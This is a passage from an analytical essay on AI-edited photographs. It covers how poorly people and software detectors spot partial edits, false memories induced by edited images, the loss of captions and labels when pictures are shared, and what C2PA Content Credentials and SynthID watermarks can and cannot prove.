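Out of 1,000 photos, 50 are edited, and she flags about 32 of them. The other 950 are genuine, but she flags about 270 of those too. The share of her flagged photos that are really edited is

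(0.05 × 0.638) / (0.05 × 0.638 + 0.95 × 0.284) ≈ 0.106,

or about 11%. If the edits have restored surroundings, her hit rate falls to 56.2% and the share to about 9%.

A photo she flags is about twice as likely to be edited as one picked at random, but her suspicion is still a poor basis for an accusation. A refund clerk with the same abilities who rejected every suspicious damage photo would turn away 270 honest customers to catch 32 dishonest ones, and would still pay the other 18. These figures assume that 1 in 20 photos is edited, and nobody knows the real rate for refund photographs. If half were edited, 69% of the photos the clerk rejected would be edited ones.

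### Looking at an edit without recognising it

People can miss an edit because they never look at that part of the picture, or because they look and see nothing wrong. Deng (2026) separated these two failures in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* by using webcams to track where 59 people looked while they judged whether photographs had been modified with AI.

The study used 60 scenes, each with an untouched version and four edited ones. The edits were either small (5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and either plausible or implausible. In one scene, the small edits replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large ones replaced a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Deng restored the original pixels outside each edit, so participants could not use damage elsewhere in the picture to detect it.

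Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edit (81%), but judged the picture correctly in only 841 (49%). They spent about 16% of their viewing time on small edits and 60% on large ones, partly because a large area is hard to avoid. Relative to their size, small edits drew more attention than large ones. Plausibility had no detectable effect on where people looked.

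An implausible edit roughly doubled the odds that viewers answered correctly and nearly halved the odds that they looked at the edit but missed it. Size had a weaker effect, which was no longer statistically significant once Deng corrected for the number of tests. Deng compares the result with an earlier experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla, even though many had looked straight at it.

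Webcams track gaze only roughly, and the main statistical model did not fully allow for differences between scenes. But the effect of plausibility is large and makes sense. It also suggests that averages from such experiments overstate how well people would spot deceptive edits, because someone trying to fool a refund clerk would avoid implausible additions such as a toaster. The tears in the White House's altered arrest photograph, for example, were far more plausible.

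### What software detectors miss

Software detectors can seem much better than people at finding partial edits. Nebioglu and colleagues tested 14 research detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine. The table compares three of them with the human participants. The detectors' false-alarm rates are calculated from their published accuracy and detection rates.

| | Ordinary edits caught | Edits with restored surroundings caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged |
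|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 63.8% | 56.2% | 28.4% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.4% | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| Sightengine | 86.2% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| B-Free, a research detector | 97.5% | 64.9% | 2.7% |

In the example with 1,000 photos, Hive would catch about 42 of the 50 ordinary edits and wrongly flag about six genuine photos. If the surroundings of each edit had been restored, it would catch only five of the 50. Restoring the surroundings cut both commercial services' overall accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited pictures from over 90% to about 55%.

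The researchers traced the drop to the autoencoder, which removes some of the fine grain that a camera leaves across a picture. One detector flagged 91% of real photographs that had only gone through the autoencoder, with nothing generated added, but 11% of pictures that contained generated content and had their original surroundings. The detector was mostly responding to how software had processed the whole file, so it could flag a picture with no change a viewer would recognise.

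Larger edits are easier to detect. B-Free caught 51% of the restored edits covering up to 5% of the picture and 99% of those covering more than 40%. Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, found a similar pattern when they tested three detectors, trained only on real and wholly generated images, on about 337,000 partial edits and 31,000 real pictures.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen edited picture a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three detectors were close to 0.5 when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and they did considerably better when it covered more than 20%. On a collection that included edits made with FLUX.1 models, none had an AUROC above 0.53.

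It is hard to tell how much of that failure is due to better editors, because the edits from FLUX.1 and Adobe Firefly were also much smaller, covering 5.5% of the picture on average, compared with 56.4% for several older tools. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) likewise reports that its detector did better on wholly generated images than on edited ones, in a test that included 100 edits matched with their originals.

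Matched pairs are a demanding test because a detector has to accept the original photograph and reject its edited version. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models, on 20 such pairs collected from pictures that had circulated online. For 17 of the pairs, most of the detectors accepted both pictures as real. The best detector, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified both pictures correctly in eight pairs. Tossing a coin for each picture would get five pairs right on average, and only four of the 24 detectors did better.

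In one pair, the original photograph shows a shopfront where two parked vehicles create a fire hazard. Someone removed the vehicles with AI and submitted the edited picture as evidence that the hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors judged both versions correctly. In another case, AI had sharpened low-resolution footage and added facial details that could not be confirmed from the recording, and 23 of the 24 detectors judged the result to be real.

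Twenty pairs are too few to rank the detectors reliably. The pairs also include only edits that someone had already exposed and matched to an original, so the most successful edits may be missing.

### Edited pictures and memory

An edited photograph can also affect people who saw the original. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in the United States, in four groups of 50. Everyone looked through 24 unedited pictures for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for another two. The first group then saw the same pictures again, the second saw a version of the set in which AI had edited 12 of the pictures, the third saw short AI-generated videos made from the originals, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set.

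The edits changed people, objects or surroundings. One altered a woman's expression and another added a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the *original* pictures, such as whether a bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted wrong answers, but not "unsure" ones, as false memories.

| Second set of pictures | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with unedited pictures | Average confidence in false memories |
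|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 2.27 | – | 4.5 |
| Videos of unedited pictures | 2.84 | 1.25 times | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.77 | 1.67 times | 5.0 |
| Videos of AI-edited pictures | 4.64 | 2.05 times | 5.4 |

The difference between the edited and unedited pictures is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The extra confidence was clearest for videos of edited pictures.

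Edits to people produced the most false memories. The share of wrong answers about people rose from 19% with unedited pictures to 42% with edited ones. It rose from 10% to 25% for surroundings and from 16% to 21% for objects. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that background edits may not be harmless. Participants who were sceptical of the media or familiar with AI filters were not significantly less prone to false memories.

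The effect occurred even though the second set was labeled "AI-enhanced image". The researchers did not tell participants what had changed, and a more specific label, such as "the bride's expression has been changed", might work better. Every group saw a label, so the experiment cannot show whether false memories would have been more common without one.

The term "false memory" may overstate what the experiment showed. Participants saw two similar versions of a picture within minutes, and some may have confused them. They were also remembering strangers' photographs, not events in their own lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an older experiment in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories of a childhood event after seeing a fake photograph of it. But those participants also did guided imagery exercises over three interviews, so the photograph was not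 the only influence.

Estimates of how often people form false memories also depend on how researchers score their answers. In the "Lost in the Mall" studies, researchers tried to convince adults that they had been lost in a shopping centre as children. A 2023 replication reported false memories in 35% of participants. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a later analysis of the same data, which found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubt about the invented details. The experiment with edited pictures is therefore stronger evidence that edits distort remembered details than that they create memories of whole events.

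Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who presented their experiment at the CHI conference in April 2025, suggested that people might eventually forget making an edit themselves. If so, Lena could open her phone in ten years and sincerely remember a wedding without Karl. Nobody has yet shown that this happens. *I'm happy even though it's not real* looked at people's edits of their own photographs but did not repeat the memory test.

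### Do edits weaken trust in every photograph?

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that realistic fakes reduce the information that genuine recordings carry. His argument is mainly about video, but it applies to photographs too. Like Cohen and Meskin, he treats a recording as informative if it makes what it shows more probable. When fakes become common, a recording of an event is weaker evidence that the event happened, even if that recording is genuine.

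Suppose there is a 10% chance that a politician attended a secret meeting. If he did, there is a 50% chance that a photograph of him there will appear. If he did not, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake will appear. Seeing such a photograph raises the probability that he attended from 10% to about 85%. If easy editing raises the chance of a fake to 10%, the same photograph raises the probability only to about 36%.

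The calculation assumes that viewers know nothing else about the photograph. A photograph from a news agency that forbids generative editing and keeps its originals is much less likely to be fake, so it remains strong evidence. Fallis's argument is therefore most persuasive for photographs from unknown sources.

Regina Rini, who also co-wrote *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that people can use recordings to settle disputes about what happened, and that they speak more carefully when they know a recording might contradict them. If people stop trusting recordings, this "backstop" weakens and lying becomes safer. The video that Nekima Levy Armstrong's husband took of her arrest was such a backstop, but only for people who still trusted it.

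Fallis and Rini explain why trust might fall, but whether it has is an empirical question. Quizzes show that people often mistake genuine photographs for fakes. Participants did so with 28% of the real pictures in Nebioglu and colleagues' study and 33% in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023). The rate was 44% in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which compared real portraits with hand-picked generated ones. In Roca and colleagues' quiz, the three pictures that people misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which had odd-looking light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter.

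When people mistake real photographs for fakes, *Seeing is not always believing* interprets this as a sign that AI pictures erode trust in accurate ones. But a quiz that asks people to find fakes makes them suspicious, and many of their answers are guesses. These quizzes also don't measure whether people trust photographs less than they did before generative editing, or how often they reject real ones in daily life.

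Most experiments on trust have used video. In one study covered by *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed people a deepfake video and asked whether they believed it and how much they trusted news. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain people trusted news on social media less. This supports part of the worry about general distrust, though the study measured trust in news, not in photographs.

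*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested more directly whether people dismiss real evidence. The researchers showed Americans reports of real political scandals, followed by statements in which the politicians falsely called the reports misinformation. The denials won back some support when people read about the scandal, but generally not when they saw it on video. At least in those experiments, recordings still worked as Rini's backstop. The researchers did not test photographs, and people may have become more suspicious of video since then.

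General distrust of photographs would probably most harm people who have only one picture and no well-known source to vouch for it. For example, a landlord could add a burn to his photograph of a tenant's worktop, then claim that she edited hers. Neither a careful viewer nor a software detector can reliably tell which photograph was edited.

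## How edited photographs lose their context

When a photograph shows no sign of editing, people have to judge it largely by what accompanies it, such as a caption, a date, a familiar source or the words "AI edit". *Context stripping* is the loss of any of these, or of the audience that knew how to interpret the picture. It can make an honest edit deceptive even if the image stays the same.

Suppose Lena posts the wedding photograph without Karl and captions it "the four of us, minus one". If a friend saves the picture and posts it without the caption, new viewers see only three people at a wedding. A relative who finds it in a shared folder ten years later may not know who made it or when, or that another version exists. Context can also disappear when only the audience changes. Lena's friends remember Karl being there, but her colleagues may not understand the caption. In Nissenbaum's theory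 of privacy, a change of recipient matters for similar reasons.

An open-frame edit removes context from inside the picture. If someone cuts Karl out of a wedding photo in which he is laughing at a toast and places him at a funeral, his face may hardly change, but viewers can no longer see what he was laughing at. The user causes this loss by making the edit, whereas a picture's caption and audience usually change after the user shares it.

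### Genuine photographs with false captions

An unedited photograph can mislead people when its caption misrepresents it, which researchers call *out-of-context misinformation*. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news photograph of the presidents of Ukraine and Singapore, which someone shared as a visit by New Zealand's prime minister. The photograph has high content integrity because the two men did meet, but nobody can tell from the pixels that the caption is false.

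Context stripping removes true information about a picture, such as its original caption. This makes it easy to add a false caption, so the two often occur together.

Out-of-context pictures are common, though estimates of how common depend on who collects the pictures. Jaidka and colleagues cite a report on 49 fact-checking organisations in which out-of-context pictures outnumbered both manipulated and AI-generated images in 2026. In *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), an AI model classified nearly 27,000 posts from X to which users had attached corrections, separating pictures attributed to the wrong event, person, place or time from altered and fake ones. Misattributed pictures were the largest group in a comparison set from professional fact-checkers, but on X they came third, behind pictures that gave a slanted impression and pictures that were decorative. Fact-checkers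 choose which claims to investigate, which may explain part of the difference. The model also makes mistakes; reviewers accepted about 79% of the labels they checked.

Jaidka and colleagues also tested whether corrections help. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw out-of-context pictures. Some then received links or a written explanation, some talked with a fact-checking chatbot, and the rest received nothing. All three kinds of correction slightly reduced people's willingness to share false claims, and the chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in how well people judged those claims. A week later, none of the corrected groups did better than the people who had received nothing.

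### A joke edit and its four viewers

Suppose a man uses an AI photo editor to add his neighbour to a photograph of a political rally, then posts it in their street's group chat with the caption "Look who I spotted! (AI edit)". The software has put its logo in the bottom corner. Someone takes a screenshot of the chat, a friend crops it to the rally scene, and a stranger reposts the cropped image with a new caption.

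| What the viewer receives | What the viewer can still know |
|---|---|
| The post in the chat | Who made the picture and that it is an edit |
| A screenshot of the post | That the poster called it an edit, though the original file's hidden information has gone |
| The picture without its caption or logo | Only what the scene appears to show |
| A repost captioned "Local teacher at Saturday's rally" | What a stranger claims about the picture |

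An AI-generated picture lost its label in February 2026, as Tuquero (2026) describes in *Was Jeffrey Epstein recently spotted in Tel Aviv?* A Reddit user posted the picture, which carried the logo of Google's Gemini, in a forum for AI images. It seemed to show Epstein, the sex offender who died in 2019, walking in Israel. Four days later, people on X were presenting it as proof that he was alive, and two of their posts reached 5 million and 5.5 million views. Many posts used a version with the logo cropped out. The picture may not have started as a photograph, but an edited photograph could lose its label in the same way.

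A determined viewer could still recover the context. Atkinson (2026), in *Purported image of Epstein in Israel is AI-generated*, explains that a reverse image search led to the uncropped image on Reddit, in which Google's tool found an invisible watermark. This method works only if the original is still online and the viewer thinks to look for it.

AI systems also rely on context to detect fakes. Yu and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on 126 posts before and after cropping them to the picture. The share of fakes detected fell by 23 percentage points when the crop removed only a visible sign of AI, by 11 points when it removed only text about the picture's subject, and by 45 points when it removed both, although only 12 posts were in that last group. The share hardly changed when the crop removed neither. Even a false caption can help with detection. One model flagged two pictures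 of cricketers because the caption placed them at a particular final, but did not flag the same pictures without the caption.

### Sharpened pictures taken as evidence

Anyone who sees only an AI-sharpened picture has lost the blurry original, which would have shown how much of the detail the software invented.

After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released security camera pictures of a "person of interest". PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that X users asked Grok to enhance them and got a different-looking man. When the authorities published a suspect's mugshot the next day, people compared it with Grok's version and argued that the police had the wrong person. A Utah sheriff's office had also shared an enhanced picture, with Grok's watermark visible, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The office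 later added that AI appeared to have enhanced the photo.

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. An AI-sharpened frame from a video of the shooting spread widely. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) traced it to a very blurry moment about a minute into the footage. In the AI version, an agent had no head, and there was a crisp wedding ring that was not visible in the original.

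People on both sides of the argument about the shooting relied on the picture. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026), some users claimed it showed a weapon in Pretti's right hand, although verified footage showed a phone. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture in the Senate while condemning the killing. His office said staff had not realised it had been "slightly edited".

The people who sharpen such pictures often mean well. Fiorella, an expert quoted by CP24 (2026), said that ordinary people used these tools because they wanted to find out exactly what had happened. But the label "enhanced" can mislead even when it is accurate, because it suggests a clearer view of the same thing. Posting the blurry frame beside the sharpened one would show viewers what the software had added, though someone could later crop out the blurry frame.

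### Satire taken as news

In early 2026, an X account labelled as parody posted AI pictures of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a child with Jeffrey Epstein. Full Fact's *Pictures of a young Zohran Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein aren’t real* reports that the pictures carried the account's name and that its profile called it an "AI-powered meme engine". The account also said it had deliberately made Mamdani a baby. The pictures followed the release of an email that mentioned his mother attending a party in 2009, when Mamdani was 18.

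Many people who reshared the pictures seemed to believe them. In *Photo Of Young Zohran Mamdani With Jeffrey Epstein*, Duke (2026) found that the broadcaster Alex Jones's account had shared a post falsely claiming that one of them proved Epstein was Mamdani's father. The watermark was still there, but it was an account name, which helps only viewers who know that the account is a joke. The clue about Mamdani's age also helped only viewers who knew when he was born.

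### How well labels survive sharing

The best recent evidence on platform labels comes from *Drowning in AI Slop*, by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026). In September 2026, they took 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools and made 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads, with rates ranging from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the posts, only TikTok had consistently written its own AI label into the files. A labelled picture from another platform will therefore usually lose its label when someone saves it and posts it elsewhere.

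EU election guidelines recommend that platforms keep labels when users reshare content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that this covers sharing on the same platform, and that labelling systems often rely on the uploader. A person who uploads a screenshot may not know there is anything to disclose. Instagram does not require users to label edited still pictures.

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 public posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 realistic fakes, of which 14 had a platform label. The audit cannot show how many of the other 29 had lost a label and how many never had one.

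There is less evidence on satire. In Borenstein and colleagues' data from X, satire was one of several rare categories that together covered fewer than 800 posts. The data probably undercount satire, because the model could have classed an AI-made parody as a fake image instead. Neither study followed individual jokes from post to repost, so neither could measure how often the jokes kept their labels.

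### Is disclosing an edit enough?

The man who added his neighbour to the rally might say that he labelled the picture and that the rest is not his fault. His argument would run like this:

1. An edit is deceptive only if its presentation is likely to give viewers a false belief.
2. He presented the picture as an edit, so his post was unlikely to do that.
3. The people who cropped the picture and wrote a new caption created a different presentation.
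4. People are responsible for their own choices and not for what others freely choose to do.
5. He is therefore not responsible for deceiving the people who saw the repost.

The claim about his own post depends on what the label said. "AI edit" could mean that he had brightened the sky, while "I added our neighbour, she wasn't there" would correct the false belief directly. A label may also fail to excuse a false claim. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though it had an AI label. Detention is severe, but viewers could take a labelled video as a reconstruction of a real collapse.

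The claim about other people's choices is too broad, because a host who gives car keys to a drunk guest shares the blame for a crash even though the guest chose to drive. The man knows that people screenshot and crop jokes, so he could foresee that strangers would believe the picture without its caption and that his neighbour might suffer for it. On this view, he was careless with his neighbour's reputation, although he did not deceive the strangers.

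An obvious objection to blaming people for misuse they could foresee is that it makes them answerable for what strangers do. Anyone can crop a cartoon, quote a novelist out of context or remove the word "fake" from a teacher's slide. If foreseeing such misuse were enough for blame, publishing satire could be wrong just because dishonest people were likely to misuse it.

That is a good reason not to hold the man responsible for everything that happens to his picture, but he should still take easy precautions against a likely and serious harm. The Reddit user who made the Epstein picture wrote, "I didn't think it would become so viral". That is believable for a post in a hobby forum, though a realistic picture of a notorious dead man was more likely to spread than a picture of a cat. The user deserves at most mild criticism, and much less than anyone who knowingly removed the logo and presented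 the picture as real.

Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, whether a picture counts as a deepfake depends partly on where people can reasonably be expected to see it. It can count even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. This test helps decide which pictures need a label, but it doesn't determine who is to blame when someone removes the label. The AI Act's labelling duty also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which probably includes the man in the group chat.

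He has a clearer duty once he learns that a stranger has reposted the picture. He can tell his neighbour, post the original photograph and ask the stranger to take the fake down, even if he did not foresee the repost.

### Marks, cartoons and smaller audiences

A visible mark inside the picture remains when the caption is lost, but a logo in the corner is easy to crop out or overlook. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 31 of 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts had a visible disclosure, and in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini sign. The man could instead write "fake" across his neighbour's figure. Someone could still remove the word with another editing tool, but they would have to do it deliberately and could not claim to have missed it.

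A cartoon is safer still, because it does not look like a photograph even when cropped. The man would lose little by using one, since his joke does not depend on anyone believing it. A cartoon would not help a couple who want a stranger removed from their engagement photo. A cartoon of the neighbour would not mislead people about where she was, but it could still be cruel and expose her to ridicule.

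Sharing the picture only with close friends means fewer people can pass it on, and those friends are more likely to know that the neighbour was away that weekend. Any of them can still forward it. If he sends it only to the neighbour, she can decide whether anyone else should see it.

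## What provenance records can and cannot show

A caption is easily lost because it sits beside the picture. A *provenance record* is attached to the picture file or recoverable from it, and describes where the picture came from and how people or software have changed it.

The simplest records are text fields inside the file. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) describes the standard fields for a photograph's caption, creator, credit and rights, which Google and Meta now also read to label AI pictures. The fields are unsigned, so anyone with suitable software can rewrite them without leaving a trace. Content Credentials add a digital signature. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press.

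### One photo from camera to platform

Suppose the cousin who photographed Maya, Tom, Lena and Karl at the wedding used a camera that supports Content Credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first such consumer camera in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phones also attach these records. In September 2026, Apple announced Reference Image, which signs photo data on the iPhone 18 Pro at capture. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature and recalls that he and other human rights campaigners raised the idea with Apple about ten years ago.

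When the cousin presses the shutter, the camera writes a series of statements, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls assertions. These might record which device created the picture and when. One assertion contains a *hash*, a long number that a fixed formula computes from the file's data. Changing even one pixel will almost certainly produce a completely different number. The camera then lists all the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. A certificate lets other people's software check the signature without knowing the key. The whole package is called a manifest.

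Lena opens the photograph in an editor that also supports the standard and asks it to remove Karl. The editor adds a second manifest, which lists the actions taken, names the original photograph as an "ingredient" and contains a hash of the new picture. The company that makes the editor signs the manifest.

The new manifest may not mention Karl, because an entry in the list of actions can be as general as "edited with generative AI". But it may include a thumbnail of the original, in which viewers could see him. The thumbnail would help anyone who wanted to know what Lena changed, but it would defeat the purpose of the edit if Karl had asked her to remove him for privacy.

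If Lena posts the picture and the platform leaves the file intact, a friend's software can check the record. The C2PA standard sets out these steps:

1. Find the newest manifest and its claim.
2. Check the signature on the claim.
3. Check the time-stamp, in which an outside service confirms when the signature existed.
4. Check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it, for example because someone stole the key.
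5. Check that each assertion matches the claim.
6. Repeat the checks for the ingredients, here the cousin's original.
7. Compute the picture's hash again and compare it with the signed one.

If the platform compresses the picture, the last check fails, even though nobody would see a difference. The standard therefore also allows a looser link, in which software uses a watermark or a visual fingerprint to find a stored copy of the record online.

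### What a valid record proves

According to C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should cover only whether provenance data is intact and belongs to the file, not whether the data is "good" or "bad". A valid record for Lena's picture would show that a particular company's editor signed this file with this history, but not whether the picture misleads anyone. Even a camera's signature on an unedited photograph has limits, because the camera will also sign a photograph of a fake picture displayed on a good screen.

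Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that the system does not reliably deliver even the narrower guarantee. They found several ways to mislead someone who checks a record:

- **Time:** They replaced a picture's time-stamp, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning.
- **Place:** The Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the part of the file that the signature protects. The researchers inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it.
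- **Stolen or misused keys:** A photographer showed that he could make a Nikon camera sign an AI picture. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still accepted the signature. Another tool rejected it, and neither mentioned the revocation.

Genuine records can also fail verification. A picture from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

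Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on these records for journalism or legal evidence until C2PA fixes the flaws. But most of their examples require deliberate cheating. A wedding guest who wonders whether Lena edited a picture can reasonably trust a record of the edit, since Lena had little reason to forge it.

### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can find. Google's AI tools add a watermark called SynthID to pictures as they generate or edit them. If someone takes a screenshot of Lena's picture, the new file will have no Content Credentials, but it will probably still have the watermark.

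Indicator, a publication about online deception, gave Google's Gemini chatbot ten lightly edited screenshots of pictures made with Gemini, and the chatbot identified all ten. It failed to identify another picture after someone cropped it heavily and added random pixel distortions.

A watermark gives a viewer much less information than a full record. SynthID can show that a participating tool worked on a picture, but it doesn't list the changes or link to the original. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* notes that SynthID cannot detect pictures from tools that do not take part. SynthID's reach grew greatly when OpenAI joined in May 2026, but many editing tools still don't use it. In August, Indicator found detectors for the output of only six of 13 AI companies, and it fooled all but one of those detectors.

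| Result of a check | What a viewer can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Content Credentials | The signer's key vouched for this file and the listed history | Whether the scene was genuine and whether someone misused the key |
| Invalid Content Credentials | The file or record changed after signing, or the certificate is no longer accepted | Whether the change affects what the picture shows |
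| No Content Credentials | Almost nothing | Whether a record ever existed |
| Watermark found | A participating AI tool probably produced or changed at least part of the picture | Which part, and whether it matters |
| No watermark found | The detector found no mark from the tools it covers | Whether another tool edited the picture or someone removed the mark |

A missing record does not show whether a photograph was edited, because both genuine and edited photographs usually lack one. Most cameras do not write Content Credentials, and an open-weight editor on someone's own computer does not have to write them. Screenshots and most uploads remove any existing credentials.

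A missing platform label is only slightly more informative. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 photos are misleading edits and that a platform labels a third of those edits, roughly the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for realistic fakes on subjects such as war and floods. If the platform never labels a genuine photo by mistake, 983 photos have no label, and about 33 of them are misleading edits. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a photo is a misleading edit from 5% to 3.4%. The reduction may be even smaller in practice, because people who intend to deceive have a reason to remove the signals that trigger labels.

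### Three readings of the Levy Armstrong picture

In January 2026, The Intercept used SynthID to investigate the White House's altered arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (The Intercept, 2026) describes how the reporters followed Google's instructions and asked Gemini to check three files: the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and the earlier version in which she was not crying. Gemini answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story saying that the White House had used Google's tools.

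Google could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. When they did, Gemini's response did not mention SynthID. It described the White House picture as "an authentic photograph" and Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the picture showed her in tears. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini's response was that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google never explained the discrepancy, and The Intercept changed its headline.

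Only the first and third answers were presented as watermark readings. The second seems to have been the chatbot's own opinion of the picture, and it was wrong. The Intercept could not tell whether the first test had falsely detected a watermark or the third had missed a real one, because the public had no easy way to check for SynthID without relying on Google.

Six months later, Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found another fault in Gemini. When a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's SynthID result for the others. Google fixed this by 16 July. Nobody has shown that the same fault caused the January confusion, and it does not obviously explain it, since Gemini gave different answers about files in the same chat in January.

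The uncertainty about SynthID did not affect the main finding. The earlier version of the photograph and the video of the arrest showed that someone had added the tears, whichever company's tool they used.

### A watermark on fake pictures and on a real one

In early December 2026, pictures spread online that seemed to show President Trump kissing his assistant Natalie Harp on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through several checking tools. ZeroGPT, a general detector that appears near the top of Google's search results, rated one picture "93% real", and imagedetector.com also rated it real with high confidence. But a check for SynthID found a watermark showing that someone had made the pictures with OpenAI's tools.

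General detectors estimate whether a picture resembles other AI pictures, and they often miss fakes. A watermark detector looks for a mark that the toolmaker deliberately added, so a match is much stronger evidence than a general detector's estimate.

A watermark does not show that a picture is false. Over Thanksgiving weekend, the congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph that many people called fake because it had a SynthID watermark. He said he had used AI only to obscure some family photos in the shot. If so, the watermark was accurate, but the people who called the whole scene fake were wrong. Novak's case against the Trump pictures therefore rests on more than the watermark. The woman does not look like Harp, and no reliable source supports the scene.

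### Whether platforms keep and show the records

In 2025, the *Washington Post* made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. According to the text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users see them, and only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial.

Indicator later ran two larger tests. In October 2025, it published 516 AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which together labelled 169 of them, or 33%. When it ran the second test in March 2026, with more than 200 new files, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

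Part of the problem was that each platform recognised only some kinds of record. The IPTC, which defines the photo metadata fields, explains that Meta's AI tool marked its pictures only with an IPTC field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise. Pinterest recognised the Content Credentials on OpenAI's pictures but not those on Google's.

Platforms, especially Instagram, appeared to label images better when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files in September 2026 than in March. The improvement is uncertain because the tests used different files and very few of them. All four platforms labelled Gemini's output, but TikTok and YouTube missed OpenAI's. Neither TikTok nor X labelled a picture from Adobe, even though Adobe is one of the standard's main backers.

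The posts that the researchers could download again had lost most of their original metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own companies' output. A friend who saves Lena's edited picture from a social network is therefore more likely to find out that AI was involved than to see what it changed.

Platforms can also wrongly label a picture as AI-made, and the person who posted it may have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined platforms' written policies and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal such a label.

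### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels only modestly reduce belief in misleading AI pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI pictures that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. Only some participants saw labels. In two experiments, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

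The label's wording mattered somewhat. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, labeling a picture as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that only disclosed AI's involvement had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

Every picture in those experiments was misleading, so the experiments could not show whether labels also make people doubt honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in Europe and the United States. Each person judged 24 posts, 12 with true claims and 12 with false ones. In each set of 12, half the posts had AI pictures and half had pictures made by people. One group of participants saw no labels, another saw correct labels on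 all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts.

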